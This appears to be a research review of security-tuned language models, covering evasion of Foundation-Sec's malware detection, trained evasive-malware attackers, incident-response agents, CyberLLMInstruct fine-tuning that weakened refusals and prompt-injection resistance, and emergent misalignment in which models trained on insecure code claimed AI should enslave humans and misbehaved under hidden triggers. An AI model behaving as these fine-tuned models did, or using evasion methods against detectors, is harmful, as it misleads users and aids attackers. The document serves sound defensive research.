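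In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) compared Cisco's model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on scripts in PowerShell, a language that administrators use to manage computers and that intruders also use. Fetterman works at Cisco Talos, the company's security research group. Because Cisco is reporting a flaw in its own model, the flaw is easier to believe than the improvement reported with it.

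The test scripts came in pairs, one harmless and one malicious. Both contained commands that often appear in attacks, so a model couldn't succeed just by noticing a suspicious word. On 74 pairs, Foundation-Sec classified every script correctly and Llama got 95.3% right. Llama's seven errors out of 148 scripts were all false alarms, so Foundation-Sec caught no more malware than Llama did. When assembling the study's main set, Fetterman dropped pairs that contained a misclassified script. If the 74 pairs come from that set, the perfect score is less impressive.

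Fetterman then took malicious scripts that Foundation-Sec had classified correctly and altered their text without changing what they do. Automatic or manual checks confirmed that each new script was valid and kept details such as web addresses. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 altered scripts, while Llama caught them all. Sixteen of the misses came from four groups of four scripts each, where Foundation-Sec missed every script. Most kinds of alteration caused no misses. Fetterman treats the results as a guide to what needs more testing, not as an estimate of how often attackers would succeed.

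Instructing Foundation-Sec to judge a script's overall purpose fixed the problem in one of the four groups but caused new misses elsewhere. In one set of 43 altered scripts, misses rose from 5 to 12.

Fetterman looked for the cause by switching off components inside the networks, or copying their activity from one script's run into another's, and measuring how the verdict changed. In both models, the evidence that a script is malicious passes through a small group of components in the same layer. Foundation-Sec therefore seems to have inherited this route from Llama, and security training concentrated it in fewer components. Interfering with the route removed about 81% of Foundation-Sec's average margin in favour of a malicious verdict.

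When an altered script fooled Foundation-Sec, the route still carried the evidence, but other computation in the network reversed its effect, so signs of an attack pushed the verdict towards "harmless". Fetterman attributes this to security training, which he says tied the model's judgement to how certain commands are usually written. This helps as long as attackers write them that way.

The explanation also led to a test that can warn of misses without using altered scripts. Fetterman removed the model's internal representation of a command and checked whether the model's confidence in a malicious verdict rose or fell. For one family of commands, confidence rose in Foundation-Sec and fell in Llama, and Foundation-Sec did miss altered scripts from that family. But that family accounts for only four of the 19 misses, so a team relying on this test alone would have overlooked most of them.

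Llama's perfect record may partly reflect a stronger tendency to label scripts malicious. Its average margin in favour of a malicious verdict was 8.15, compared with 3.75 for Foundation-Sec, so an alteration had to reduce the margin by more to change the verdict. The models were not compared at the same false-alarm rate, and a lower threshold might have let Foundation-Sec catch some of the scripts it missed, with some loss of accuracy. But a difference in threshold would not explain why the internal signal reversed in Foundation-Sec and stayed positive in Llama.

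It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the security text. Foundation-Sec and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are both based on Llama 3.1 8B, but each had its own training in following instructions. Either the training on security text or the instruction training could have produced the brittleness. Separating their effects would require testing the models from before and after each stage.

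### Accuracy and robustness

A benchmark tests a detector on collected files, but an attacker can choose a file because the detector misses it. In terms of the min-max objective, accuracy depends on the detector's errors on the original files *x* and robustness on its errors on the worst altered versions *x*′, so one can improve while the other gets worse.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes experiments that added altered malware, some of it wrongly labelled, to a classifier's training data. With the wrongly labelled samples, the classifier's F1 scores stayed stable while its detection of altered malware collapsed. Correctly labelled samples made the classifier harder to evade than it had been originally. The two outcomes would have been hard to tell apart from F1 scores alone.

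The adversarial training in *REPLICANT* would look like a failure if judged by F1 alone. A defender needs both F1 and the detection rate for altered malware to know what the training achieved.

The same is true of Foundation-Sec. If all seven of Llama's errors were false alarms, Llama flagged about 9% of the harmless scripts. These scripts were unusually suspicious, so the rate would be lower in everyday use, but a company that runs thousands of scripts a day might still prefer Foundation-Sec and accept some missed attacks. The choice depends on how often attackers alter their scripts in ways that fool Foundation-Sec, which the study did not measure. Its defensive gain could be positive for a company that mostly faces routine attacks and negative for one that faces a determined intruder.

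### Evasive samples as attack tools

An evasive sample is working malware that a detector misses, so the ability to make one is an offensive capability, and it can be a serious one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes samples, made in collaboration with researchers at Gmail, that got past Gmail's entire malware-detection pipeline.

Defenders often make their training samples the same way an attacker would. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes a method in which the defender runs a working attack against an undefended detector, keeps the samples that evade it and trains on their features. An attacker could run the same program for a different purpose and get the same output.

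McFadden and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of the uplift from such a program. They let their learned attacker practise on one detector and then attack another, which returned only "malicious" or "benign". Across 1,764 combinations of detectors, the attacker got 78.8% of the malware through within 20 attempts. An attacker that chose at random from the same list of changes got 59.4% through, and the best earlier attack got 65.2%. Learning therefore added 19.4 percentage points over random choice and 13.6 over the best earlier attack. Most of the success came from detectors that were easy to fool and from the list of changes, which McFadden and colleagues took from earlier research.

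The trained attacker is more dangerous to release than the samples it produces. When McFadden and colleagues reused samples that had fooled the practice detector, only 43.3% got past the target. The attacker did better because it could keep altering a sample after each failure, and it could do this for malware it had never seen. It also did better against ageing detectors, with a success rate of 95.4% on malware from three years after the target's training period. A release would most endanger organisations that rarely update their detectors, and would benefit those that regularly harden theirs by letting them train against the attacker.

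Novices would probably gain more than experts from a tested generator of evasive malware or a collection of finished samples. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports recurring difficulty in getting such generators to work reliably, and either resource would spare a novice that work. The paper's own collection may be less useful to attackers than its size suggests, because many of its samples evade only weaker classifiers.

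Defenders can get some of the protection without making working malware. Lucas and colleagues also trained a network on files whose most influential bytes they had changed without keeping the programs working. Detection of the three attacks rose by 26, 16 and 36 percentage points, though detection of ordinary malware fell from 96% to 86%. Bostani and colleagues had better results with altered feature lists that need not correspond to any real app. One such method raised their deep network's detection by 59.3 points for the full-knowledge attack and 48.4 for the zero-knowledge attack, with no loss of F1. An attacker who obtained this training data would get no working malware from it, but might learn which features the detector relies on.

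Like EMBER's features-only release, this does not help with language models, which have to read the scripts themselves. An altered script tests such a model properly only if it still works as an attack. Cisco advises security teams to test fine-tuned models on such scripts before using them, so the teams will have to produce some.

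## Incident-response models trained on logs of attacks

After a detection model flags an attack, someone still has to stop it and repair the damage. An incident-response model takes evidence of the attack as input and writes the response. Its training examples have the attack data in the prompt and the response in the answer, so it learns to respond to attacks rather than write them.

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026 AAAI Summer Symposium) describes an incident-response model trained on logs of attacks. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model, small enough to run on one graphics processor, and added a planning agent that simulates possible actions before choosing one.

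### Where the training data came from

Real incident records are hard to get. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) attributes the shortage largely to privacy and confidentiality, which ordinary anonymisation often fails to protect. Gao and colleagues instead used a public collection that Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu had made for an earlier response model in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025).

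Hammar and colleagues attacked their own test network with scans, password guessing and known exploits. They wrote 500 question-and-answer pairs from the resulting logs, choosing the correct answers by hand. That was too few for fine-tuning, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 generate similar examples for other systems and attacks, which brought the total to 68,000. Fewer than 1% of the examples therefore come from attacks that actually happened, all of them in a laboratory.

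Gao and colleagues trained on 50,000 of the pairs. A typical prompt contains a description of the system, its logs, a summary of the incident and a task, and the answer includes reasoning steps that explain it. The model learns to judge how far a recovery has got, to predict the next security alerts and to propose the next action. Six yes-or-no entries record the progress of a recovery:

- **Containment**: the attack can't spread further.
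- **Assessment**: the defender knows its scope and severity.
- **Preservation**: the forensic evidence is safe.
- **Eviction**: the attacker has lost access.
- **Hardening**: the same attack would not work again.
- **Restoration**: services are running and users can reach them.

All six entries are 0 when a recovery starts and 1 when it ends. On 17,600 further examples, the model got all six right 98% of the time. These examples seem to come from the same mostly synthetic collection, so the score may show only that the model learned the collection's conventions. Alerts were harder to predict. The model's F1 was between 0.74 and 0.88 for the four most common attack patterns but only 0.57 for normal activity, where the alerts are false alarms with no pattern to learn.

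### One incident, from alert to action

One example incident involves two connected subnetworks of Windows XP servers. An alert reports the CryptoDefense ransomware, and the log shows the infected server contacting an outside address that the attackers use to control it.

The agent first guesses the attacker's tactic and estimates the recovery state, which is all zeros at the start. The model then proposes three candidate actions. For each one it simulates three complete recoveries, alternately predicting the new state and choosing another action until all six entries are 1. The estimated cost of taking action *a* in state *s* is the average over those simulations:

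*Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1/*M*) · [*C*<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *a*) + … + *C*<sub>M</sub>(*s*, *a*)]

Here *C*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the total cost of simulated recovery *i*, and *M* is 3. The agent takes the action with the lowest *Q*.

Suppose one candidate is to disconnect the infected server and block the outside address, and another is to run one more malware scan. If simulations of the first take 6, 6 and 7 actions, its *Q* is the average, 6.3. The scan leaves the state unchanged, so its simulations might take 7, 7 and 8 actions, which gives a *Q* of 7.3. The agent would choose the first candidate because its *Q* is lower. Disconnecting the server is also the first step of the reference plan for this incident. The plan's remaining steps are to look for other machines contacting the same address, copy the infected disk as evidence, wipe it, upgrade the servers, and restore the data from a backup.

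After each action, the agent compares the alerts that arrive with the ones it predicted. If they differ substantially, it prompts OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a more likely tactic and plans again. This step sends details of the incident to an outside company, which a defender could avoid by using only a small local model.

The simulations are meant to weed out "hallucinated" actions, which sound sensible but bring recovery no closer. If each candidate independently has a 30% chance of being useless, the chance that all three are useless is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Hammar and colleagues proved that their version of the planner will choose a useful action whenever there is one, provided that it runs enough simulations and

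δ > 2η · *J* · (*J*′ + 1)

where δ is the smallest saving in recovery time from any useful action, η bounds the error in the model's predictions of the next state, and *J* and *J*′ are the longest true and predicted recovery times. This is a severe condition. If both recovery times are 13 steps and δ is one step, η has to be below about 0.003. In their experiments, hallucinations fell more slowly than the theory allows as the number of candidates grew, and Hammar and colleagues took this as a sign that the conditions were not fully met.

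The ransomware example is also easier than most real incidents because the prompt's summary already names the malware and the infected server, and establishing those facts is often the hard part. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on investigating reconstructed intrusions from unverified leads. On average, the models gathered sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the available logs could reveal, and the records they cited in their reports supported only 25.0%.

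### How much the training helped

Gao and colleagues tested their agent on incidents from four public datasets. Their "recovery time" was mostly a count of steps. Each action added one unit, an unnecessary action added one more, and a plan that never reached full recovery scored 20.

| System | Recovery time | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' agent | 10.3 | 3% |
| Hammar and colleagues' earlier model | 13.46 | 3% |
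| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 4.48% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 4.21% |

The abstract reports recovery up to 23% faster than frontier models, but that figure matches the gap to Hammar and colleagues' fine-tuned model. The gap to Gemini is 36%. The comparison may also be unfair. The scores for the other four systems are identical to those in the earlier paper, so they were probably carried over, although the new study used GPT-5.2 as its judge. GPT-5.2 also advises the agent during planning and may score plans that follow its advice more highly. All the frontier models in the table are well behind the current ones.

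The agent needed about 20 minutes of computing to produce a five-action plan. Hammar and colleagues point out that ransomware can encrypt files or spread during a delay of only a few minutes, so a team would want to disconnect the server before the plan arrived.

Both teams measured the effect of fine-tuning by testing their systems without it. Recovery time rose from 10.3 to 20.87 in Gao and colleagues' test and from 13.46 to 25.68 in Hammar and colleagues'. In the earlier test, failed recoveries also rose from 3.0% to 12.6%. The 20.87 figure needs checking because Hammar and colleagues reported the same number for their own system without planning. The defensive gain still looks large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from attack data, because the same examples also taught the model the six stages and the expected form of an answer. Neither team trained a version on the response plans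 without the logs.

Familiarity with the test attacks may also have helped Hammar and colleagues' system. On two of the four datasets, the best frontier model came within 0.2 steps of it, and on one of those the frontier model was slightly ahead. The system's largest lead, 12.41 steps against 16.71 for Gemini, was on logs from Hammar's testbed software. All three exploits they name for that dataset were among the attacks on which the 500 original training examples were based.

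### Replaying the attack

*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a later system that carries out the recovery in an emulated company network of about 33 components, instead of having a language model grade a written plan. One fine-tuned model infers the sequence of attack actions from the alerts. The system replays that sequence in the emulated network, and if the effects differ from what the defender saw, the model revises the sequence. A second fine-tuned model plans the recovery, and a general model turns the plan into commands, which the agent tries out in the emulated network.

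The system recovered the network in 90%, 88% and 86% of trials against attackers of increasing skill. The best of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered it in 72%, 67% and 60% of trials against the same attackers. The system also planned for longer, averaging 80 to 107 minutes, compared with 28 to 90 for the other models.

In the simplest scenario, the first model identified only half of the attack actions, yet the recovery rate was highest. Either a good recovery doesn't require a full account of the attack, or the success test doesn't detect damage that the model missed. Every attack action in the three scenarios was also among those that Hammar and colleagues ran to create the original training examples, so the results provide little evidence about performance on unfamiliar attacks.

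### Detection rules written from attack runs

Attack evidence can also help defenders without becoming training data. In *Building an Adaptive Agentic Cybersecurity System with NVIDIA Nemotron* (2026), NVIDIA describes a project with the security company CrowdStrike in which some agents attack a test network and others write detection rules from the traces. NVIDIA makes the models and CrowdStrike sells the security platform, so both have an interest in good results.

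An attacking agent attacks an isolated test network, modelled on NVIDIA's computing infrastructure and reviewed by its security experts, while CrowdStrike's sensors record what happens on the machines. A defensive agent receives the attack trace and the sensor data, identifies the steps that existing detection rules missed, and writes new rules. Automatic checks reject rules with invalid syntax and rules tied to a particular address or user. The system then replays the recorded attack against each rule, and a separate model reviews the rule. The system tests the rules that pass against a new attack, and the attacking agent uses information about which of its actions they caught to look for another way in.

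Nemotron 3 Ultra, which coordinates the defensive work, received these traces as context, along with tools. For the project, CrowdStrike trained one model, the smaller Nemotron 3 Super, to write and repair rules, apparently without using the traces. It first trained the model on general cybersecurity text and then fine-tuned it on 9,349 examples of writing and correcting queries. In reinforcement learning, the model's reward depended on how closely the events its query found in synthetic logs matched those found by a reference query.

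The share of generated rules that caught the recorded attack rose from 16.5% with Ultra and a standard set-up to 41.9% with the trained model, better tools and more context. Because all three changed at once, the result doesn't show how much the training contributed.

A rule that catches the recording it was written from may still miss the next attack. *FORGE* (2026) describes an academic system that also writes rules from records of working exploits, but it checks them against those same records. NVIDIA's test on eight new attacks is more demanding:

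| Result | Open Nemotron system | System using a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that caught the recorded attack | 11 | 35 |
| Of those, rules that caught at least one new attack | 5 (45%) | 10 (29%) |
| Average new attacks caught per rule | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Rules that also passed the false-alarm test and final review | 3 | 0 |

The three rules in the last row together caught all eight new attacks, which is impressive for so few rules. But the numbers are so small that if two of the five successful Nemotron rules had failed, Nemotron's rate would have been 27%, slightly below the frontier system's. All the attacks belonged to one family of scenarios, and NVIDIA acknowledges that it had too little ordinary traffic to estimate false alarms in real use. *CTI-REALM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write detection rules from threat reports, covers Linux machines and two kinds of cloud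 environment. A test of that breadth would give better evidence of whether the approach generalises.

NVIDIA's design keeps the attack knowledge in traces that the defensive agent reads when it needs them. A proposal to pass findings from attack-trained agents to defensive ones, covered under "Rules for holding attack data and for access to models trained on it", does the same. Defenders can delete traces or restrict access to them much more easily than they can remove or restrict what a model has learned.

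### Training with and without attack records

No published study seems to have trained the same response model with and without real attack data. The closest comparison is in *Lev-3B* (Betthauser, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes several versions of a small, three-billion-parameter model trained at Cisco to classify logs. One version was trained on general questions and on supercomputer logs labelled normal or anomalous. Another was also trained on attack records, 544 from Splunk's public collection and 771 synthetic. Accuracy at identifying which of 130 attack techniques a log showed was 4.5% without the attack records and 35.8% with them.

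Training on the attack records lowered the model's F1 on its other task, finding anomalies in one supercomputer's logs, from 91.8% to 77.5%. Adding 28,740 examples of general log questions raised it to 88.3% and increased accuracy on attack techniques in unfamiliar kinds of log from 34.3% to 42.1%. A defender who adds attack data may need to add general log data as well.

Betthauser and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between the scores may be due to chance. On the attack-technique task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.5% with five examples in its prompt and no special training. For this task, training on attack data mainly gave a small, cheap model some of the ability a frontier model already had.

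*Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (Niloy, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement. After fine-tuning on logs from 70 staged attacks and 800 ordinary sessions, three small models told normal from suspicious activity with 90% to 97% accuracy, up from about 8%. However, 8% is far worse than guessing. Attacks make up 8% of the sessions, so if the test data have a similar mix, a model that called everything suspicious would score 8% and one that called everything normal would score 92%. Naming the attack techniques is a harder and more informative test, and the best model was exactly right 42% of the time.

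### Offensive skill before and after training

Neither Gao and colleagues' symposium paper nor NVIDIA's account reports a test of offensive skill before and after training. The uplift is plausibly small in both cases, but nobody has measured it.

The response model probably offers attackers little uplift, mainly because its answers consist of recovery states, alert categories and defensive actions. The exploits behind the original examples are also old and public, with identifiers from 2010 to 2017. Predicting which alerts an attack will trigger could in principle help an intruder stay hidden, but the model predicts only a broad category and a priority level. The later system from Gao, Chen and Li is closer to offence because one of its models learns to output attack sequences. However, those sequences name known actions and their targets, and reconstructing an attack from alerts is easier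 than finding a way into a new network.

The model that CrowdStrike trained for NVIDIA's project writes log queries, which are of little use to an attacker. NVIDIA does not list the contents of the cybersecurity text used in the first stage of training, so the model might have learned more about attacks from it. The attacking agent and its traces are more sensitive, since the traces record successful routes through a network built to resemble NVIDIA's own.

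Records of real incidents can also be used to train models for attack. CrowdStrike (2026) announced a family of models trained on its sensor data and fifteen years of incident-response work, with one model for defence, Blue Solano, and one for attack, Red Tempest. CrowdStrike didn't specify which records it used to train each model. It gave figures for detection, speed of repair and cost, but none for Red Tempest's ability to attack.

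Hammar and colleagues have published their fine-tuned model, so anyone could run it and the original DeepSeek model on a test such as Cybench and compare the scores. The comparison would show whether fine-tuning had changed the model's attack skill, but not whether it had made the model more willing to help an attacker.

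## CyberLLMInstruct: what security fine-tuning does to a model's safety

Training on attack data can make a language model better at attacks, or more likely to help someone who asks for one. Researchers measure ability by checking whether the model's output works against a target, as in the tests under "OpenAegis and Feyospace: training on exploits and measuring the result". They measure compliance by checking whether the model answers requests it should refuse.

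An attacker needs both. If a model answers a share *c* of harmful requests, and a share *s* of those answers work, the share of requests that produce something usable is

*h* = *c* · *s*

Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests (*c*) and 20% of its answers work (*s*), so *h* is 2%. If fine-tuning raises *c* to 80% and leaves *s* unchanged, *h* rises to 16%, although the model has learned nothing new about attacks. But for an attacker who can already get around the refusals, *c* starts close to 100%, so *h* is about 20% both before and after fine-tuning, and only a rise in *s* would help.

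### The dataset and the tests

*CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) mainly measured willingness. The three researchers, from the University of Kent, gathered security material from several sources, filtered it and turned it into 54,928 instruction-response pairs. They call the data "pseudo-malicious" in a follow-up paper, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (2025). The data describes attacks step by step, in words and rough program outlines, but contains no working harmful code. Malware accounts for 35% of the pairs, phishing and other deception for 25%, and attacks that overload a service or intercept its traffic for 20%.

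Unlike the incident-response examples, CyberLLMInstruct has its attack data in the answers, so a model trained on it learns to write descriptions of attacks.

The researchers fine-tuned seven open-weight models, with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, for three passes through the data. They tested each model against ten kinds of risk listed by OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The list includes prompt injection (input written to make a model depart from its instructions), leaks of private information, misinformation and runaway output. Testing software called DeepEval combined 25 weaknesses with 11 ways of strengthening an attack, for a total of 275 attacks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the attacks and GPT-4o judged the replies. Scores range from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure).

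| Model | Prompt injection, before | Prompt injection, after | Average of all ten risks, before | Average of all ten risks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
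| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.35 |

Every model's score fell for every risk, and the smallest of the 70 falls was 0.32. ElZemity and colleagues suggest that larger models start out safer and lose more. The averages give little support for this, since Llama 2 70B started level with Mistral 7B and lost slightly less.

*CyberLLMInstruct* also reports gains in security knowledge. On CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test, the best fine-tuned model answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. Scores depend partly on how the researchers' software extracts the chosen option from a model's reply, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format. Even a real increase in knowledge is only modest evidence of defensive gain, because answering multiple-choice questions is a very different task from detecting an intrusion.

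### Weaker refusals or offensive uplift?

The fall in safety scores means that the fine-tuned models more often gave replies that GPT-4o rated unsafe. It doesn't show that those replies would have helped an attacker, because GPT-4o judged the text and the test didn't run anything against a target. A confident but useless outline of an attack could therefore count as unsafe.

Many of the tests have little to do with attacks on computers. The ten risks include false statements and excessive output, and a model can do worse on both without becoming more useful to a criminal. ElZemity and colleagues repeated their tests with garak, an NVIDIA testing tool that includes requests for malware. They grouped those requests with tests for toxic language, so the published figures don't show the malware results separately.

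The fine-tuned models also took longer to complete the DeepEval tests, from 17 minutes longer for Phi 3 Mini to 68 minutes longer for Llama 2 70B. ElZemity and colleagues say this is because the original models refused quickly, while the fine-tuned ones wrote detailed answers. The longer times are consistent with weaker refusals, but training on long responses could make a model slower even if it refused just as often.

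Harmless training data can weaken refusals too. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B became easier to attack after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film-review sentiment, or code. Adding harmful examples made the problem worse. *SafeCOMM* (2025) reports similar damage from telecommunications text and helps explain it. The researchers compared the fine-tuned telecom models with versions that had no safety training, token by token. On harmful requests, the two differed in the first few tokens and then quickly converged. A model could begin with a refusal and then help anyway, which suggests that its safety training mainly affected how its answers began.

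The format of the data may also matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work which found that, among harmless examples, those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage to safety. CyberLLMInstruct's step-by-step descriptions probably include many lists. ElZemity and colleagues' published comparison does not include the same models trained on harmless security text in the same format, so it cannot isolate the effect of the attack content.

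Even if the attack content caused the whole fall in safety, the uplift would depend on what attackers could already do. All seven models are open-weight, so anyone able to fine-tune them can weaken their refusals without this dataset and gains little from one more compliant model. A novice could gain something from a security product built on a compliant model, up to the limit of the model's capabilities.

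The lower prompt-injection scores may be a bigger problem for defenders. A security assistant has to read emails, logs and files written by attackers, who can put instructions in them. If Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.15 reflects how it would handle such material, fine-tuning made the model less suitable for the defensive work it was meant to do. This would reduce the defensive gain even if there were no offensive uplift.

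### Rewording the training examples

In the follow-up paper, ElZemity and colleagues tested a remedy. They reworded every pair in the dataset to add misuse warnings, statements about the law and responsible disclosure, and an explanation of how defenders use the information. They intended to keep the technical content the same. Many commercial models refused to do the rewording, so the researchers used DeepSeek-R1, which has weaker safeguards and could run on their own machines. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the reworded data and ran 14,395 garak tests.

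| Risk | Tests | Failures, original model | Failures, after CyberLLMInstruct | Failures, after reworded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 5,425 | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
| Leaks of private information | 370 | 15.4% | 55.6% | 11.8% |
| Data and model poisoning | 2,170 | 11.8% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| Unsafe handling of output | 1,280 | 8.4% | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| Excessive independence | 60 | 12.8% | 61.8% | 9.3% |
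| Weaknesses in stored text representations | 1,180 | 20.0% | 61.9% | 6.5% |
| Misinformation | 3,910 | 14.9% | 72.9% | 19.7% |

The malware requests are in the "data and model poisoning" row. Overall, the reworded data undid nearly all the damage, and the model did better than the original on every risk except misinformation. The result for excessive independence is based on only 60 tests, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

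This is good evidence that the wording of security data affects how a model behaves after training, but weaker evidence that rewording makes attack data safe. An automatic grader may rate a model as safer because it has learned to add warnings, even when its answers still contain the attack instructions. If the technical content is unchanged, the model also still has the knowledge, and someone with the weights could train it to be more compliant. Rewording would therefore mainly reduce *c*, the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

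ElZemity and colleagues write that rewording keeps the data technically useful, but the follow-up gives no knowledge score for the model trained on the reworded data. A CyberMetric score for that model would show whether the warnings reduced the defensive gain.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked it to. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this in February 2025 and call it emergent misalignment (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, with no warning or comment. On similar requests outside the training set, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

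The researchers also asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Its outputs included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and dangerous advice in response to harmless questions. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, while weaker models gave almost none.

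Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with three others:

| What users asked for in training | What the answers contained | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Help with code | Code with undisclosed flaws | Often misaligned |
| Help with code | Secure code | No similar effect |
| Insecure code, for example for teaching | The same flawed code | No similar effect |
| Harmful help | The harmful help | No similar effect |

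The model trained to give harmful help complied with harmful requests, as jailbroken models do, but the insecure-code model usually kept refusing them. A test of refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment entirely, and low refusal rates like those CyberLLMInstruct seems to cause don't establish it. ElZemity and colleagues' tests for toxic or illegal content might detect either jailbreak-like compliance or emergent misalignment, so the results can't show which one a model has.

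Researchers are still working out the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to erosion of earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had no such training. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that general misalignment is more stable than misbehaviour confined to the training task and fits the training data with a lower loss, so training tends to produce the general version. They got a model to learn the narrow version by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of output probabilities is from another.

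### Why the teaching request matters

The teaching version uses the same answers as the original experiment and changes only the requests, so the insecure code alone can't have caused the broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues think the assistant's apparent intent is what matters. An assistant that gives flawed code without a warning misleads someone who asked for working code, but not a teacher who asked for flawed examples.

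This is encouraging for defenders, because much attack data comes with an honest explanation of what it is. A training example might pair an intrusion log with the verdict "malicious", or an exploit with a request to check whether a protection works. By the same reasoning, an unlabelled exploit in the answer to an ordinary programming question is riskier, because it looks like sabotage. A developer who collects code in bulk might include such examples by accident, and removing a dataset's labels to save space could make it more dangerous to train on. The section "Token inoculation: marking hazardous text instead of deleting it" describes a related method that marks hazardous text during training.

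The teaching experiment is also a cleaner test than the rewording of CyberLLMInstruct. ElZemity and colleagues changed the instructions and responses together, so it's unclear from their results whether the new context or the new answers caused the difference. Neither approach limits a model's ability, because a model trained on requests for insecure code still gets 6,000 examples of how to write it.

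### Hidden triggers

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the teaching version was less safe than it had seemed. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data and asked the same eight questions. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the questions in their usual form. The researchers then made each question resemble the training requests by presenting it as part of preparing materials for a class and adding a note about legitimate purposes. The share of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%, averaged over seven training runs. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both forms, so the classroom wording alone did not cause the misaligned answers.

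GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with 0.3% misaligned answers in the classroom form. The original finding holds up fairly well for GPT-4o, the model Betley and colleagues first studied, but less well for a more capable one. Both models are old, and it would be risky to assume that current ones behave like GPT-4o.

Defenders are likely to meet this problem in ordinary use. Someone who fine-tunes a model on labelled exploits will probably use it to analyse exploits, so its everyday prompts will look like its training data. The model could pass a test made of general safety questions and still misbehave in the work it was trained for. Unrelated questions written in the style of security requests would be a better test.

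Mixing in harmless data has a similar weakness. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) showed that emergent misalignment can also arise from reinforcement learning, and Betley and colleagues cite it for the finding that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. Dubiński and colleagues found the effect at much lower shares, so keeping the share of attack data small may not prevent it. When 20% of the data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave few or no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When told to format their answers like code, they gave misaligned answers 22.3% and 31.2% of the time, respectively. Some misalignment of this kind remained even with 5% insecure code. The researchers also found the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1 after training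 on a mixture that included bad security advice.

Further training on harmless conversations worked better than mixing them in. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o's rate with the code-style instruction fell to 0.41%. That is above the original model's zero, but low enough that a developer might reasonably prefer to do the harmless training last.

Labels can become triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with an added instruction that explained the bad code by saying the model was "a malicious, evil assistant". This method, called inoculation prompting, is meant to keep the bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary use. It prevented most misaligned answers when the model had no special instruction. But some harmless instructions, including one to be direct and honest, brought the misalignment back, though they did not cause it in the original GPT-4.1 or in a model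 trained on secure code. Using a single fixed label on all attack data may therefore be a poor choice, although the teaching dataset used varied wording and still left a trigger in GPT-4.1.

All these experiments used small, artificial datasets, and the insecure code, unlike most attack data, was written to deceive. But Betley and colleagues name fine-tuning for red-teaming as a common industry practice that could have such side effects. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so screening the data is not a complete solution.

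## Claude Sonnet 4.5: training chosen to favour defenders

Developers can also leave out of training the security skills that mostly help attackers. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose language model that it released in September 2025. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small research team trained the model to find flaws in code, patch them, and look for weaknesses in simulated company systems. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

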